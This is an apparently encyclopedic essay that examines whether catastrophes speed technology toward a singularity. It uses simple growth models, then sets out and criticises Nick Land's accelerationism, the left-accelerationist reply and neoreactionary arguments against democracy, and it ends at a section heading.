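# Whether catastrophe could drive technological progress toward a singularity: accelerationist scenarios

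## What the claim says and how to test it

Accelerationism is a family of views that the technological and economic processes of capitalism ought to intensify, or inevitably will. Some accelerationists also hold that wars, depressions, plagues and political breakdowns speed up technological progress, because people invent under pressure, rivals must outdo one another to survive, and the institutions that ordinarily slow change weaken. They think that if this goes on long enough, it ends in a singularity, a point at which technology, usually through AI better than any human, advances so fast that nobody can foresee what follows.

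Stated that loosely, the claim is nearly impossible to refute, because some invention follows almost any catastrophe (a shock that destroys lives, wealth or institutions on a large scale) or crisis (a milder and more common shock). Quiet decades produce inventions too, so the test is whether technology ends up further along than it would have without the shock. Determining that takes some definitions and a little algebra.

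### What a singularity is

In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity where it goes to infinity. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the term to technology. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled him describing accelerating progress as heading for a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the idea back further, to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration", and he went on to predict that the rate of progress would become infinite by 2025 at the latest.

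Neither man was thinking of superhuman machines. The statistician I. J. Good introduced that idea in 1965, when he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. It is an example of positive feedback, a process whose output increases its own input, so its growth accelerates.

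In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the two ideas. He treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity and thought that without it, accelerating technology would produce only a glut of riches. He thought such intelligence could arise through AI, computer networks that "wake up", intimate links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

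Many more accounts of the singularity have appeared since then, and Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, says the careful ones share three elements. Acceleration means that some quantity, such as computing power per dollar or economic output, grows at an increasing pace. Discontinuity means a break in history after which earlier experience is no guide. It is usually compared to the event horizon of a black hole, which no outside observer can see past. Superintelligence means minds, whether machines or enhanced humans, so far beyond ours that IQ scores would be uninformative. A person can accept only some of these elements. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no discontinuity, since on a cosmic scale superintelligence would be one more step in a long growth of complexity.

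The claim about catastrophe is much easier to test if these elements are kept separate. No past war or plague produced a superintelligence, so the historical cases can show only whether a shock sped up technological growth. The claim that a shock could lead to a singularity needs a further argument that faster growth then leads to still faster growth.

The effect of a catastrophe also depends on how certain the singularity is. Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong position, which holds that technology will inevitably transform humanity, from a weak one, which holds only that it probably will. Vinge held the strong position, that a singularity will happen if it can. So did the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity in the mid-2040s. He granted that progress in each technology levels off but argued that a faster-improving one always takes over. If the strong position is right,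 a catastrophe can only change the date. The weak position, which Fisher and Severini illustrate with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the singularity depend on present trends continuing, and a catastrophe could stop them.

### Accelerationism and its branches

Accelerationism traces back to Paris after the uprising of 1968. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path might be to push the market's dissolving of old bonds further, instead of withdrawing from the market. Benjamin Noys, a critic of this line of thought, named it accelerationism in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). Nick Land, its most radical exponent, had already left British academia by then. He taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and described capitalism as a self-propelling process heading toward a machine intelligence that would leave humanity behind.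 He later embraced the Dark Enlightenment, or neoreaction, an anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian current of thought.

Left accelerationists, chiefly Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, want to speed up technology and use it for ends beyond capitalism. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, favours the fastest possible technological growth, above all in AI. People can want faster technological progress without welcoming disaster. Srnicek and Williams, for example, hope to take over capitalism's machinery in working order, so a general collapse would defeat their aim.

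Since the 2010s, some neo-Nazis have called themselves accelerationists, meaning that they commit or encourage violence to bring down society and found a white ethnostate in its place. The gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used the term this way. Researchers call this militant accelerationism. It grew out of American neo-Nazi writing from the 1970s onward. Several analysts suspect that the word reached the far right from Land's circle through neoreaction, but the ideas are otherwise unrelated. Militant accelerationism is not a theory of technology and has no bearing on whether catastrophes speed up invention.

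### Four mechanisms

Writers who think that crises speed technology up usually have one of four mechanisms in mind, and they often slide between them.

The most familiar mechanism is need. A blockade, an epidemic or a fuel shortage makes one problem urgent and its solution valuable, so inventors and investors turn to it. Economists call this directed innovation. It shifts invention toward a particular problem but need not raise the total amount of invention, since chemists who spend a war working on synthetic rubber, for example, are not working on other problems during those years.

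An emergency can also frighten a government into spending on a scale it would never attempt in normal times, and into waiving rules on procurement, licensing or safety review that it would normally defend. This could well increase the total amount of invention, because the new money can pay for research that nobody would otherwise have done. But the government must still be able to borrow, pay people and give orders.

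In the breakdown mechanism, catastrophe helps by destroying whatever stood in technology's way, such as guilds, regulators, entrenched firms, or perhaps whole systems of government. The economist Joseph Schumpeter's creative destruction, in which new firms and methods displace old ones, is the mild commercial version. Neoreactionaries have a political version in mind. The argument holds only if obstruction was what held technology back and the collapse spares what technology depends on, such as universities, courts and reliable electricity. A catastrophe can hardly work through emergency and breakdown at the same time and in the same place, because emergency requires a strong state and breakdown requires a broken one.

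The fourth mechanism is competition, which Heylighen describes in general form in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*. Whoever gets more output from the same resources tends to win, and the others must copy the winner or disappear. Efficiency therefore keeps rising, and because more efficient societies also have more time and energy for research, the process reinforces itself. Vinge made a similar argument for why nobody could prevent the singularity. He thought the military and economic advantage of automation was so great that forbidding advances in automation "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

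Neither argument involves catastrophe. Car makers and soft-drink companies undergo this kind of selection every day. An accelerationist has to add that a catastrophe makes selection harsher and that harsher selection produces more progress, which is not obvious. Selection needs variety, and a catastrophe that kills inventors and bankrupts young firms reduces it. Heylighen's account also fits poorly with the breakdown mechanism. He counts the growth of institutions that reduce conflict as part of progress, and he explains acceleration largely by a shared medium, such as the internet, that spreads one person's solution to everyone else. A shock that cut those connections would slow the process he describes.

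### Direction, rate and date

Three different claims hide in the sentence "crisis speeds up technology".

- Crisis changes the direction of invention, so that more of it goes to some problems and less to others.
- Crisis raises the overall rate of invention.
- Crisis makes a singularity come sooner than it otherwise would.

Each version of the claim requires more evidence than the one before. A surge of patents in one field is enough to show that technological progress changed direction. Showing that its rate changed requires looking at all of technology, including the work that people dropped. The common measure is total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Even that can mislead, because an economy recovering from a slump can grow quickly just by putting idle machines and workers back to use.

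To bring a singularity forward, the extra progress must also reach the technologies that lead to one. A better seawall would hasten an intelligence explosion only very indirectly, if at all. The extra progress must also outweigh whatever the catastrophe destroyed. The break-even condition is how much faster progress must be after a catastrophe to make up for what was lost. This depends on how technology grows, and two simple models give quite different answers.

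### Breaking even under exponential growth

Suppose that a catastrophe knocks technology down by 20% and then, by whatever mechanism, raises its growth from 2% to 3% a year. Call the level just before the shock 1. After t years the old path would have reached e^(0.02t), while the new path reaches 0.8 × e^(0.03t). The two meet when e^(0.01t) = 1/0.8 = 1.25, which gives

t = ln(1.25)/0.01 ≈ 22 years.

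In this example, the world has worse technology for 22 years than it would have had without the catastrophe, even though technology grows 50% faster throughout. In general, if the catastrophe destroys a fraction s of technology and adds Δg to the growth rate, catching up with the old path takes −ln(1 − s)/Δg years.

Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so a singularity in this model can only mean crossing some threshold, such as the level at which machines can carry on AI research unaided. The catastrophe brings the crossing forward only if it would otherwise have been more than 22 years away. With the catastrophe, reaching twice the present level would take about 31 years instead of 35, but reaching one and a half times the present level would take slightly longer, 21.0 years instead of 20.3.

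All this assumes that the faster growth lasts, and growth driven by an emergency may well not. To make up the lost ground, the extra percentage points of growth, added up year by year, must total about 22. If the boost fades after a decade, growth must average 4.2% over those ten years, more than double its old rate.

### Breaking even under hyperbolic growth

The second model has a true singularity. Ord (2026) retells a toy example by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose that computers double in speed after two years, and that the researchers who improve them are themselves programs running on those computers. The researchers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings have happened by then.

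If a catastrophe halves the speed of the computers at the outset, the first doubling takes four years and the second takes two. The singularity then arrives after eight years, twice as long as without the catastrophe.

The equation behind this pattern is dA/dt = kA², where A is the level of technology and k is a constant. The growth rate is kA, so it rises as technology does, whereas in exponential growth (dA/dt = kA) it stays at k. Solving the equation shows that 1/A falls by k every year and reaches zero after 1/(kA) years, when A becomes infinite. If 40 years remain, technology must now be growing at 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. Losing 20% of A would cut that growth to 2% and extend the remaining time to 50 years. To restore the original date, k would have to rise by 25% permanently. If the increase were temporary, k would have to double for ten years, for example, or triple for five.

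| Technology lost | Years to regain the old exponential path if growth rises from 2% to 3% | Hyperbolic growth: 40 remaining years become | Lasting rise in k needed to keep the old date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 42 | 5% |
| 20% | 22 | 50 | 25% |
| 50% | 69 | 80 | 100% |

The models also differ in how the delay depends on when the catastrophe happens. With exponential growth at 2% and no boost, a 20% loss delays every threshold by 11 years, however far off it is. With hyperbolic growth, the delay is a quarter of the time remaining, or ten years when the singularity is 40 years off and two and a half years when it is ten years off.

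### What the models assume

The exponential model assumes that the growth rate does not depend on how much technology already exists, so a catastrophe changes the rate only through one of the four mechanisms. The model fits rich countries over the last two centuries fairly well. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that output per person in the United States has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year.

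The hyperbolic model assumes that technology speeds its own growth and that nothing impedes it. It fits better over thousands of years. Roodman fitted such a model, with random shocks added, to estimates of gross world product going back to 10,000 BCE. The fit implied that output would explode in a median year of 2047. Roodman read this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal prediction of infinite output. He also estimated weaker feedback than the equation above assumes, with the growth rate rising roughly as the 0.55 power of output instead of in direct proportion. With that exponent, a 20% loss lengthens 40 years to about 45 instead of 50, so k has to rise by only 13%.

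A well-known extrapolation of the same kind has just expired. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and found that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday. According to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the formula gave fairly accurate projections until about 1993, then became less accurate as people chose to have fewer children. Population growth departed from the curve without a catastrophe. An accelerationist could fairly reply that if k can fall for reasons outside the model, it can also rise for such reasons. But the equation treats k as given, so support for that claim has to come from evidence about particular shocks.

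There are also reasons to doubt that technology will ever reach a singularity. The one economists usually raise is that ideas get harder to find. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI systems that do AI research, technology goes to infinity in finite time if the returns to research exceed a threshold, and growth slows down if they fall below it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) derives a similar condition for the whole economy, which depends on the returns to research and on how much output rises when investors expand every input that money can add to. A burst of emergency research after a catastrophe moves an economy along its path without lifting it over such a threshold, so it would not lead to a singularity if returns are too low.

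Ord adds that real feedback loops take time, because somebody has to design the next chip or train the next model. However large the improvement at each step, growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time per step shrinks toward zero quickly enough. Ord thinks the time per step is much more likely to reach a minimum, after which growth would settle into a very fast exponential. Catastrophes can lengthen each step by wrecking chip factories and cutting supply chains, an effect the simple equation leaves out. Extra money does not necessarily shorten the steps again.

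A 20% loss of technology is a drastic assumption, because catastrophes destroy people and buildings far more readily than knowledge. Heylighen describes a model by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues that tracks population and technology separately. In it, more people make more inventions, and better technology supports more people. If a plague kills a fifth of the population but leaves technology intact, technological growth immediately drops by a fifth, then recovers as the population climbs back toward the number that technology can feed. The plague therefore delays progress, but by less than the table suggests. The model closely matches world population from 500 BC to 1962 but fails after that, when richer societies stopped turning their gains into larger families, so a modern population might not recover in the same way.

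Positive feedback can also amplify a decline. Roodman's model includes a term for whatever wears the economy down regardless of the economy's size. When that term is negative and constant, it cancels growth at some level of output. A shock that leaves output above that level delays the singularity, and the break-even calculations apply. If a shock pushes output below it, the decline reinforces itself and the singularity never comes unless something outside the model reverses the fall.

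## Nick Land's theory of runaway capitalism

The growth models above include positive feedback without explaining where it comes from. Nick Land tries to explain it by describing capitalism as a self-propelling process. In his theory, wars, failing governments and paralysed institutions are mostly how this process looks to the people living through it.

Land makes most of the argument in three texts. Land delivered *Meltdown* as a talk at the University of Warwick in spring 1994, according to The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). It mixes philosophy with cyberpunk fiction, and the editors who reprinted it in Land's *Fanged Noumena* (2011) call such writings "theory-fictions". *Teleoplexy* (2014) is a dense series of numbered notes, and *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) is a short magazine article. Most of the catastrophes are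 in *Meltdown*, but the reasoning is easier to follow in the two later pieces.

### Commerce and industry feed each other

Land starts with saving and the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea that roundabout methods of production yield more than direct ones. A fisherman who spends a week weaving a net eats less that week and more afterwards. Part of the larger catch can feed him while he builds a boat, and the boat may earn enough to pay for a bigger one. Capital accumulates as people divert resources from consumption into better equipment, so Land treats technology and economics as a single process, which he calls "techonomic".

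Commerce and industry drive each other's growth in a feedback loop. Nobody builds a factory that can make a million shirts without hope of reaching a million buyers, and the factory's cheap shirts then attract buyers who used to sew their own. Land argues that any process driven by its own output will normally accelerate, so he thinks steady or slow growth is what needs explaining.

This is true but doesn't fully support his argument, because exponential growth also involves positive feedback and never reaches infinity. Land needs the growth rate itself to keep rising, and neither of the later essays explains why it must.

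*Meltdown* contains something like a growth law in a list of dates that Land calls "compression thresholds": 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps between them halve each time, from 256 years to 1, as in Solomonoff's example of the self-improving computers, so the series converges on 2012. Land attributes the dates to a logistic curve, although a logistic curve flattens as it nears a ceiling. He doesn't say what quantity crossed a threshold on each date. He also predicted that nothing human would make it out of the near future, and that forecast failed, since 2012 has passed. The later essays give no dates.

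Another difficulty is that most runaway processes burn out. Fires run out of fuel and speculative bubbles burst. In a passage quoted by Ireland (2017), Land responds by distinguishing short-range runaway, which merely inflates some quantity until it collapses, from long-range runaway, which lasts because the circuit redesigns itself as it goes. He has in mind changes like industry's moves from steam to electricity to computing. Kurzweil makes a similar claim, that a faster-improving technology always takes over from a slower one. Both claims have the same gap, since past successors don't guarantee another.

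### What holds the loop back

A thermostat turns off the heating when a room gets too warm. This is negative feedback, which corrects departures from a set state. Land thinks governments, moral codes, families and regulators do the same for society. In *Meltdown* he collectively calls them the "Human Security System".

Land calls the opposite tendency deterritorialization, Deleuze and Guattari's term for detaching something from the setting that fixed its place and use. Their example, which Land quotes in another essay of the 1990s, comes from Marx's account of how capitalism began. A peasant with a place in a village and duties to a lord becomes a worker who can go anywhere but owns nothing, and so must sell labour for wages. Money changes in a similar way when it is no longer tied to particular uses and can buy anything, including that worker's time. Capitalism can start when such workers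 and such money meet. In the *Quick-and-Dirty Introduction*, Land says that accelerationism has never really been about anything but deterritorialization.

Since explosions are dangerous and rarely last, Land expects modern societies to spend most of their political effort on governance, which he calls the controlled explosion. The examples in *Teleoplexy* range from central banking to the balance of power between states. Land thinks this distorts people's view of their situation, writing that "it is the prison, and not the prisoner, who speaks". People encounter the explosion through the institutions that control it, so they ask which future they want, as if the choice were theirs.

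Land traces this view to two famous passages. In an 1848 speech, Marx said that protective tariffs were conservative, whereas free trade broke up old nations and pushed the conflict between workers and owners to an extreme. He said he favoured free trade only because it "hastens the social revolution". The second passage, from Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus*, contrasts pushing the market further with the economist Samir Amin's advice that poor countries withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari compared his advice to fascist economics, and took the phrase "accelerate the process" from Nietzsche.

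Marx supported free trade because he expected it to destroy capitalism. Land also supports it, but not for that reason. He holds that capitalism constantly destroys its own earlier forms, so intensifying it is the same as destroying it. He considers Schumpeter's creative destruction to be all of capitalism except whatever slows it down.

Deleuze and Guattari were more cautious than Land. They held that capitalism also reterritorializes, or ties people down again in new ways, and in their later *A Thousand Plateaus* they warned that deterritorialization can do harm. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė* ("The Ecstasy of Acceleration"), points out that Land dismisses those warnings. Tuomas also notes that Deleuze and Guattari hoped groups of people would free themselves from capital, whereas Land describes capital freeing itself from people.

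### How the means become the end

People build machines to serve human purposes. Land argues in *Teleoplexy* that this order reverses as the loop tightens, and production goes on for the sake of more production. Competition helps explain why. An owner who spends profits on yachts tends to lose ground to one who spends them on better machinery, so resources gradually shift to those who reinvest, whatever anyone would have preferred. Land coined the word "teleoplexy" for this tangle of purposes.

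Land often writes as if capital had plans of its own. That would be hard to defend literally, but he also says that the purpose is simulated. He compares it to teleonomy, the biologists' word for the apparent purpose that natural selection produces, as in an eye that seems designed to see. Land claims that market selection can likewise build something that appears to have goals, and that at some stage the difference between apparent and real goals stops mattering.

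Finance extends this process into the future, because expectations about things that don't exist yet affect what people work on now. The price of a share depends on the earnings people expect, so a company that has never made a profit can hire thousands of engineers because of what investors think it might become.

In the 1990s, Land and others at Warwick formed the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), which coined the word hyperstition for a story that helps to make itself true. A rumour that a bank is failing can work this way if it leads depositors to withdraw their money. In an essay published alongside *Teleoplexy*, Reed (2014) cites a less sinister case, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of how traders' use of a formula for pricing options helped to shape the market that the formula described.

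According to Land, the loop ends in an intelligence explosion. Prices already combine information held by millions of people and direct resources accordingly. If markets came to value self-improving machines above everything else, much more money would flow into them, and the machines would in turn make markets better at valuing things. In Land's account, the whole economy is the equivalent of Good's ultraintelligent machine, and engineers only supply its components.

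Land also correctly expected connectionist systems to go further than expert systems, a view that many AI researchers doubted in 1994. Expert systems follow rules that programmers write, while connectionist systems are networks of simple units that learn from data. When he wrote *Meltdown*, Land thought that only connectionist systems could become explosive, and that nobody would be able to predict their behaviour. Today's leading AI systems descend from those networks.

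Land is right about networks, but that doesn't support his argument about prices. Investors put money into whatever they expect to be profitable, and self-improving machines are only one candidate. If ideas get harder to find so quickly that AI research falls below the threshold for explosive growth, a perfectly working price system would direct money away from it. To rule this out, Land would need evidence about the returns to research, which a theory of capitalism can't provide.

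### Where crisis comes in

In *Meltdown*, crisis first appears as a product of the loop, because trade and technology break down the social order as they speed up. Land lists world wars in which global commerce defeats one rival after another, from the Holy Roman Empire and Napoleon's Continental System to the Third Reich and the Soviet bloc. He then describes a crisis in the rich countries of his own day, in which capital moves to Asia, Western governments panic and turn protectionist, welfare states decay, politics collapses, and the resulting "cultural toxins" speed up the decay in a vicious circle.

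In this last passage, disintegration speeds up. Land assumes that technology gains from it, but in 1994 he gave no mechanism. The *Quick-and-Dirty Introduction* comes closer to giving one. Decisions take time, and people treat the time available as constant. If events keep getting faster, that time shrinks until any response comes too late. A thermostat that reads the temperature an hour late will keep heating a room that is already too hot, and a legislature that needs five years to regulate an industry may end up regulating one that no longer exists. After 2004, the gaps between the dates on Land's list are shorter than a five-year parliamentary term.

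In Land's account, acceleration disables the institutions that might have restrained it, and so speeds up further. He compares this to a hydrogen bomb, in which a smaller atomic explosion compresses the main fuel until it ignites. The compression stands for the collapse of society's ability to decide, and the resulting explosion stands for modernity.

This is the breakdown mechanism from the previous section, except that the obstacles fall without any outside shock. Land's argument fairly clearly implies that institutional failure is both a symptom and a cause of acceleration, since it results from one turn of the loop and speeds up the next. Other catastrophes don't play both roles. An earthquake that levels a port and its factories weakens the loop's driving force, and nothing in Land's argument suggests that technology would advance faster as a result.

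Real catastrophes usually weaken both the restraints on technology and the loop that drives it, so the outcome depends on how much they weaken each. Suppose that the loop alone would make technology grow by 5% a year and that restraints take off three percentage points, leaving 2%. A crisis that weakens the restraints by a third raises growth to 3%. If the same crisis also weakens the loop by a fifth, from 5% to 4%, growth returns to 2%, and if it weakens the loop by two fifths, growth falls to 1%. Land never discusses this trade-off, although the wars on his list closed markets and killed engineers as well as destroying empires.

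Land's theory also has a more mystical strand. In 1994, Land and Sadie Plant, who worked with him at Warwick, wrote: "Catastrophe is the past coming apart. Anastrophe is the future coming together." Mackay and Avanessian use the line as the epigraph to their introduction to *#Accelerate* (2014), an anthology of accelerationist writing. The idea is that the same event looks like collapse from inside history and like assembly from the viewpoint of the future it leads to. Ireland concludes that catastrophe, viewed indifferently, is another word for novelty.

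This describes some events well. The enclosure of common land was a disaster for many English villagers, but according to Marx it also helped create industrial capitalism. As a general rule it is useless, because nobody can take the outside viewpoint until afterwards, and many collapses led to nothing much.

### The quarrel with the left

Srnicek and Williams share Land's enthusiasm for technology but reject his view of where it comes from. Their *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) opens with climate breakdown and declares that neoliberalism, the free-market order of recent decades, is inherently unable to produce a more modern future. Williams sets out the case against Land in *Escape Velocities* (2013).

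Williams says that Land's picture made some sense in the 1990s, when communism had just fallen and the internet was new. But by 2013, capitalism seemed to yield little more than slightly better consumer gadgets amid political inertia. It had not dissolved traditional life, either. The governments of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan deregulated markets while promoting old-fashioned family values, as one would expect from Deleuze and Guattari's idea of reterritorialization. Williams also accuses Land of confusing speed with acceleration, because an economy that can only pursue more accumulation may move very fast without going anywhere new.

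Left accelerationists therefore want to separate technology from capitalism, beginning with the existing systems of finance, production and logistics. Williams thinks the pursuit of profit leaves potential untapped in much scientific research, and that only political action will release it.

Part of this has aged badly, because AI has advanced much faster since 2013 than a story of gadgets and inertia would suggest, and private companies have led much of the work. The point about family values holds up better, because markets can speed up while old restraints remain or even return.

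Williams also repeats a more technical objection by the philosopher Reza Negarestani, who argues that a process based on computation can't drive the kind of runaway that Land describes. Computers work in discrete steps and round off their measurements, whereas nature is continuous, and in complex systems tiny rounding errors grow until the model no longer matches the world. The objection seems weak. These errors limit how far ahead a computer can forecast the weather, but designing a better chip doesn't require an exact simulation of nature.

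Land replies that the separation of technology from capitalism is "wholly artificial". He defines capital as whatever social factor produces acceleration, and concludes that anything that can sustain acceleration must be capital. He therefore dismisses left accelerationism as a contradiction in terms. He describes its programme as Leninism without the New Economic Policy, the partial return to private trade that Lenin allowed in the 1920s.

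But a definition can't settle the dispute. Suppose a socialist government took over the data centres and laboratories, and technology then advanced faster than before. Srnicek and Williams would say they had been right, while Land would have to classify the government as capital. They would disagree only about what to call what had happened. Three years before that reply, in *Teleoplexy*, Land had allowed that left accelerationists might use a state to disrupt capitalism's path to the singularity. That claim is more interesting than the definition because it leaves the outcome open.

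### "The worse, the better"

Noys used the name accelerationism to criticize French thinkers of the 1970s who reasoned that if capitalism generates the forces that will dissolve it, radicals should push it to extremes. He called this an exotic variant of *la politique du pire*, the belief that things must get worse before they can get better. His *Malign Velocities* (2014) treats the cult of speed as an ideological fantasy.

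The charge applies to Land differently than it does to a revolutionary who welcomes every recession. The revolutionary is relying on misery to bring down the system. Land isn't waiting for the system to fall, so a recession that left it intact wouldn't disappoint him. But both are ready to count other people's suffering as progress, and Noys's objection to that doesn't depend on any forecast.

Reed criticises the gamble on factual grounds. She argues that expecting more turbulence to break capitalism assumes that capitalism depends on stability, whereas the response to the 2008 financial crisis left the existing economic order stronger. Reed compares the result to a fairground ride that whirls its passengers round without taking them anywhere. It supports Land less than it may seem to, because a crisis can entrench an economic system without improving its technology.

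### Could the loop destroy what it runs on?

Factories and data centres need electricity, water, supply chains and, for now, people. Tuomas argues that Land celebrates one side of capital's growth and overlooks the other, and contrasts Land's vision of a technological singularity with the threat of climate breakdown. Climate damage is a difficult case for Land's theory because capital's feedback loop produces it. The damage grows with output and could eventually weaken the forces that drive the loop instead of those that restrain it.

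Land could reply that he never expected the biosphere to survive, since *Meltdown* lists its dissolution into the technosphere among the things to come. But then the order of events matters. The loop may continue without us if machines can mine, build and repair without human help before the damage becomes severe, but otherwise it stops. Land calls mankind the "temporary host" of the process, and he writes in *Meltdown* that "intelligent infections tend their hosts", a standard capitalism would fail if it wrecked its host too early.

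In *Teleoplexy*, Land concedes that research could refute the expectation of a singularity. He writes that a full explanation of why would amount to an ecological theory of the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity reshapes the planet, but he does not develop the idea.

### What would count against the theory

If capital is by definition whatever accelerates, no observation can show that capital fails to accelerate. *Teleoplexy* is more open to evidence. In it, Land says that accelerationism has a real subject only if the process it describes exists in nature and history, and that research might confirm or disconfirm this. He suggests looking at productivity, competitiveness and the value of capital assets, but he also gives reasons to distrust the figures. Prices are relative, governments manipulate money, and statisticians record the computers and 3D printers people buy as consumer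 goods, although they can be used for production. Each of these points is reasonable, but together they let a believer explain away any disappointing figure.

The steady rate of American growth since 1820 is hard to explain if capitalism's basic tendency is explosive growth. Land could reply that restraints held growth back, but they would have had to strengthen at almost exactly the same pace as the feedback loop for two centuries, through world wars, the creation of the welfare state and the deregulation of the 1980s. A simpler explanation is that the feedback in a modern economy is only strong enough to produce exponential growth. A sustained rise in the growth rate, from AI for instance, would weaken this objection.

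Collapsed states offer another test of Land's theory. If restraint is what holds technology back, a country whose government fails while its workshops and universities survive should advance faster than its well-governed neighbours. If such countries regularly fell behind, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

Land's theory would also be weaker if governments deliberately slowed AI development and kept it slow for decades, because that would show that there was still time to decide. Land half expects such attempts. He writes that large institutions could obscure or divert the path to a singularity, and that someone might abort it in the name of "friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be safe for humans. Because his theory allows for these possibilities, it can't also treat the outcome as inevitable.

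An intelligence explosion would by itself give Land's theory only limited support, since I. J. Good predicted one without any theory of capitalism. The support would be stronger if the explosion arose from market competition that no government or company could stop. If it came from a secret state programme, which Land also considers possible, it would provide little evidence about markets.

### From Warwick to Silicon Valley

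Land resigned from Warwick in 1998 and later moved to Shanghai. His essay that named the Dark Enlightenment found readers online in the 2010s, but he remained a marginal figure. During Donald Trump's first presidency, Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer* reported that Yarvin was said to have the ear of Trump's adviser Steve Bannon and that Land had no such access.

His standing has changed since then. Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* (2025) notes that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking. Andreessen's firm, a16z, has discussed Land on its podcast, and VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes a party for Land in San Francisco attended by Yarvin and the musician Grimes, among others. The New Yorker reports that some of Land's followers in the city want to bring on an AI takeover as fast as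 possible. Academic interest continues on a smaller scale. Legal Theory Blog's *Rawlinson on Nick Land's Transcendental-Materialist Jurisprudence* (December 2026) announced a paper on a 1993 essay by Land about law.

Admirers, parties and podcasts show that people in the technology industry enjoy reading Land, but not that he has changed what anyone builds. The strongest claim of influence came from the occult researcher Conrad Flynn, who told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2025 that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley". Asked about this in Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* (2025), Land said that he had "no idea" and was not in regular contact with anyone there. He added that it hardly mattered. In his view, Flynn and Carlson imagined that a wild idea of his had shaped Silicon Valley, when the influence ran "completely the other way", a remark d'Ancona also quotes in *Nick Land,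 the dark magus of AI*.

That answer fits a theory in which capital uses people and their ideas, and never the reverse. It is harder to reconcile with hyperstition, the idea that stories can help make themselves true. If they can, a prophecy of machine takeover that investors and engineers admire could help cause that takeover. And if the takeover happened because enough of them set out to cause it, it would be poor evidence that nobody had a choice.

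## The Dark Enlightenment and political breakdown

In the 1990s Land blamed a "Human Security System" for holding capitalism back. By 2012 he mostly blamed democracy. He took much of his case against it from Curtis Yarvin, an American software engineer who began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007. Yarvin's blog started neoreaction, and Land's *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), a long series of online essays, gave the movement its other name.

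"The Dark Enlightenment" contains a political version of the breakdown mechanism. Land argues that democracy uses up the wealth and habits on which progress depends, that voters can't reverse this, and that democracy therefore ends in collapse. He thinks only a collapse is likely to revive the West.

### Why Land expects democracy to fail

Land borrows a comparison between kings and elected politicians from the libertarian economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe. A hereditary king owns his country and will pass it on to his heirs, so he has a reason to keep it in good condition. An elected politician is a caretaker for a few years who can't sell the country or pass it on, and so does best by taking as much as possible before leaving. Land thinks party competition makes this worse, because a government that builds up a surplus leaves it to opponents, who will spend it on their own supporters.

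Economists use the term time preference for how strongly people favour having something now over having it later. Land more or less equates civilisation with falling time preference, since people who care about the future save, study and build. He argues that democracy raises time preference again, because voters reward politicians who hand out benefits today and defer the cost through debt, inflation or neglected investment. Thrifty politicians lose their seats, so government keeps growing. Right-wing governments occasionally pause the growth, but Land considers reversing it "beyond the bounds of democratic possibility".

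Land also makes the argument in terms of feedback. People tend to correct their mistakes when they bear the consequences themselves, and tend not to when they can spread those consequences over everyone else. "You decide what you do, but then vote on the consequences," he writes. His example is Greece, which joined the euro and could then borrow at nearly German interest rates, so it lost the warning that higher rates would have given.

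Land claims that democracy "consumes progress", as a parasite lives off its host. An obvious objection is that most of the world's richest countries are democracies. Land replies that industry came before democracy, so something else created their wealth. His claim is testable because it implies that countries should grow more slowly after they democratise.

### The Cathedral

Yarvin thinks voters put up with this because of the Cathedral, his name for the universities, the press and the civil service. He thinks these institutions shape what respectable people believe, and that they share an outlook without anyone coordinating them. He traces that outlook to the Puritans of seventeenth-century England and New England, and regards modern egalitarianism as their Protestantism without God. Land adopts all this and describes dissent from equality as heresy.

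American academics and journalists lean left on average, and they influence opinion. Yarvin, who calls them the Cathedral, makes the much stronger claim that they ultimately hold power in the United States. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard, and Columbia agreed to pay over $200 million to settle a similar dispute. These events count against Yarvin's claim, because those who hold ultimate power don't usually have to pay a government to settle disputes. A federal judge later found the Harvard freeze unlawful, and a neoreactionary might say that the Cathedral was defending itself. But if both defeats and victories count as evidence of the Cathedral's power, the idea explains very little.

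### The state as a business

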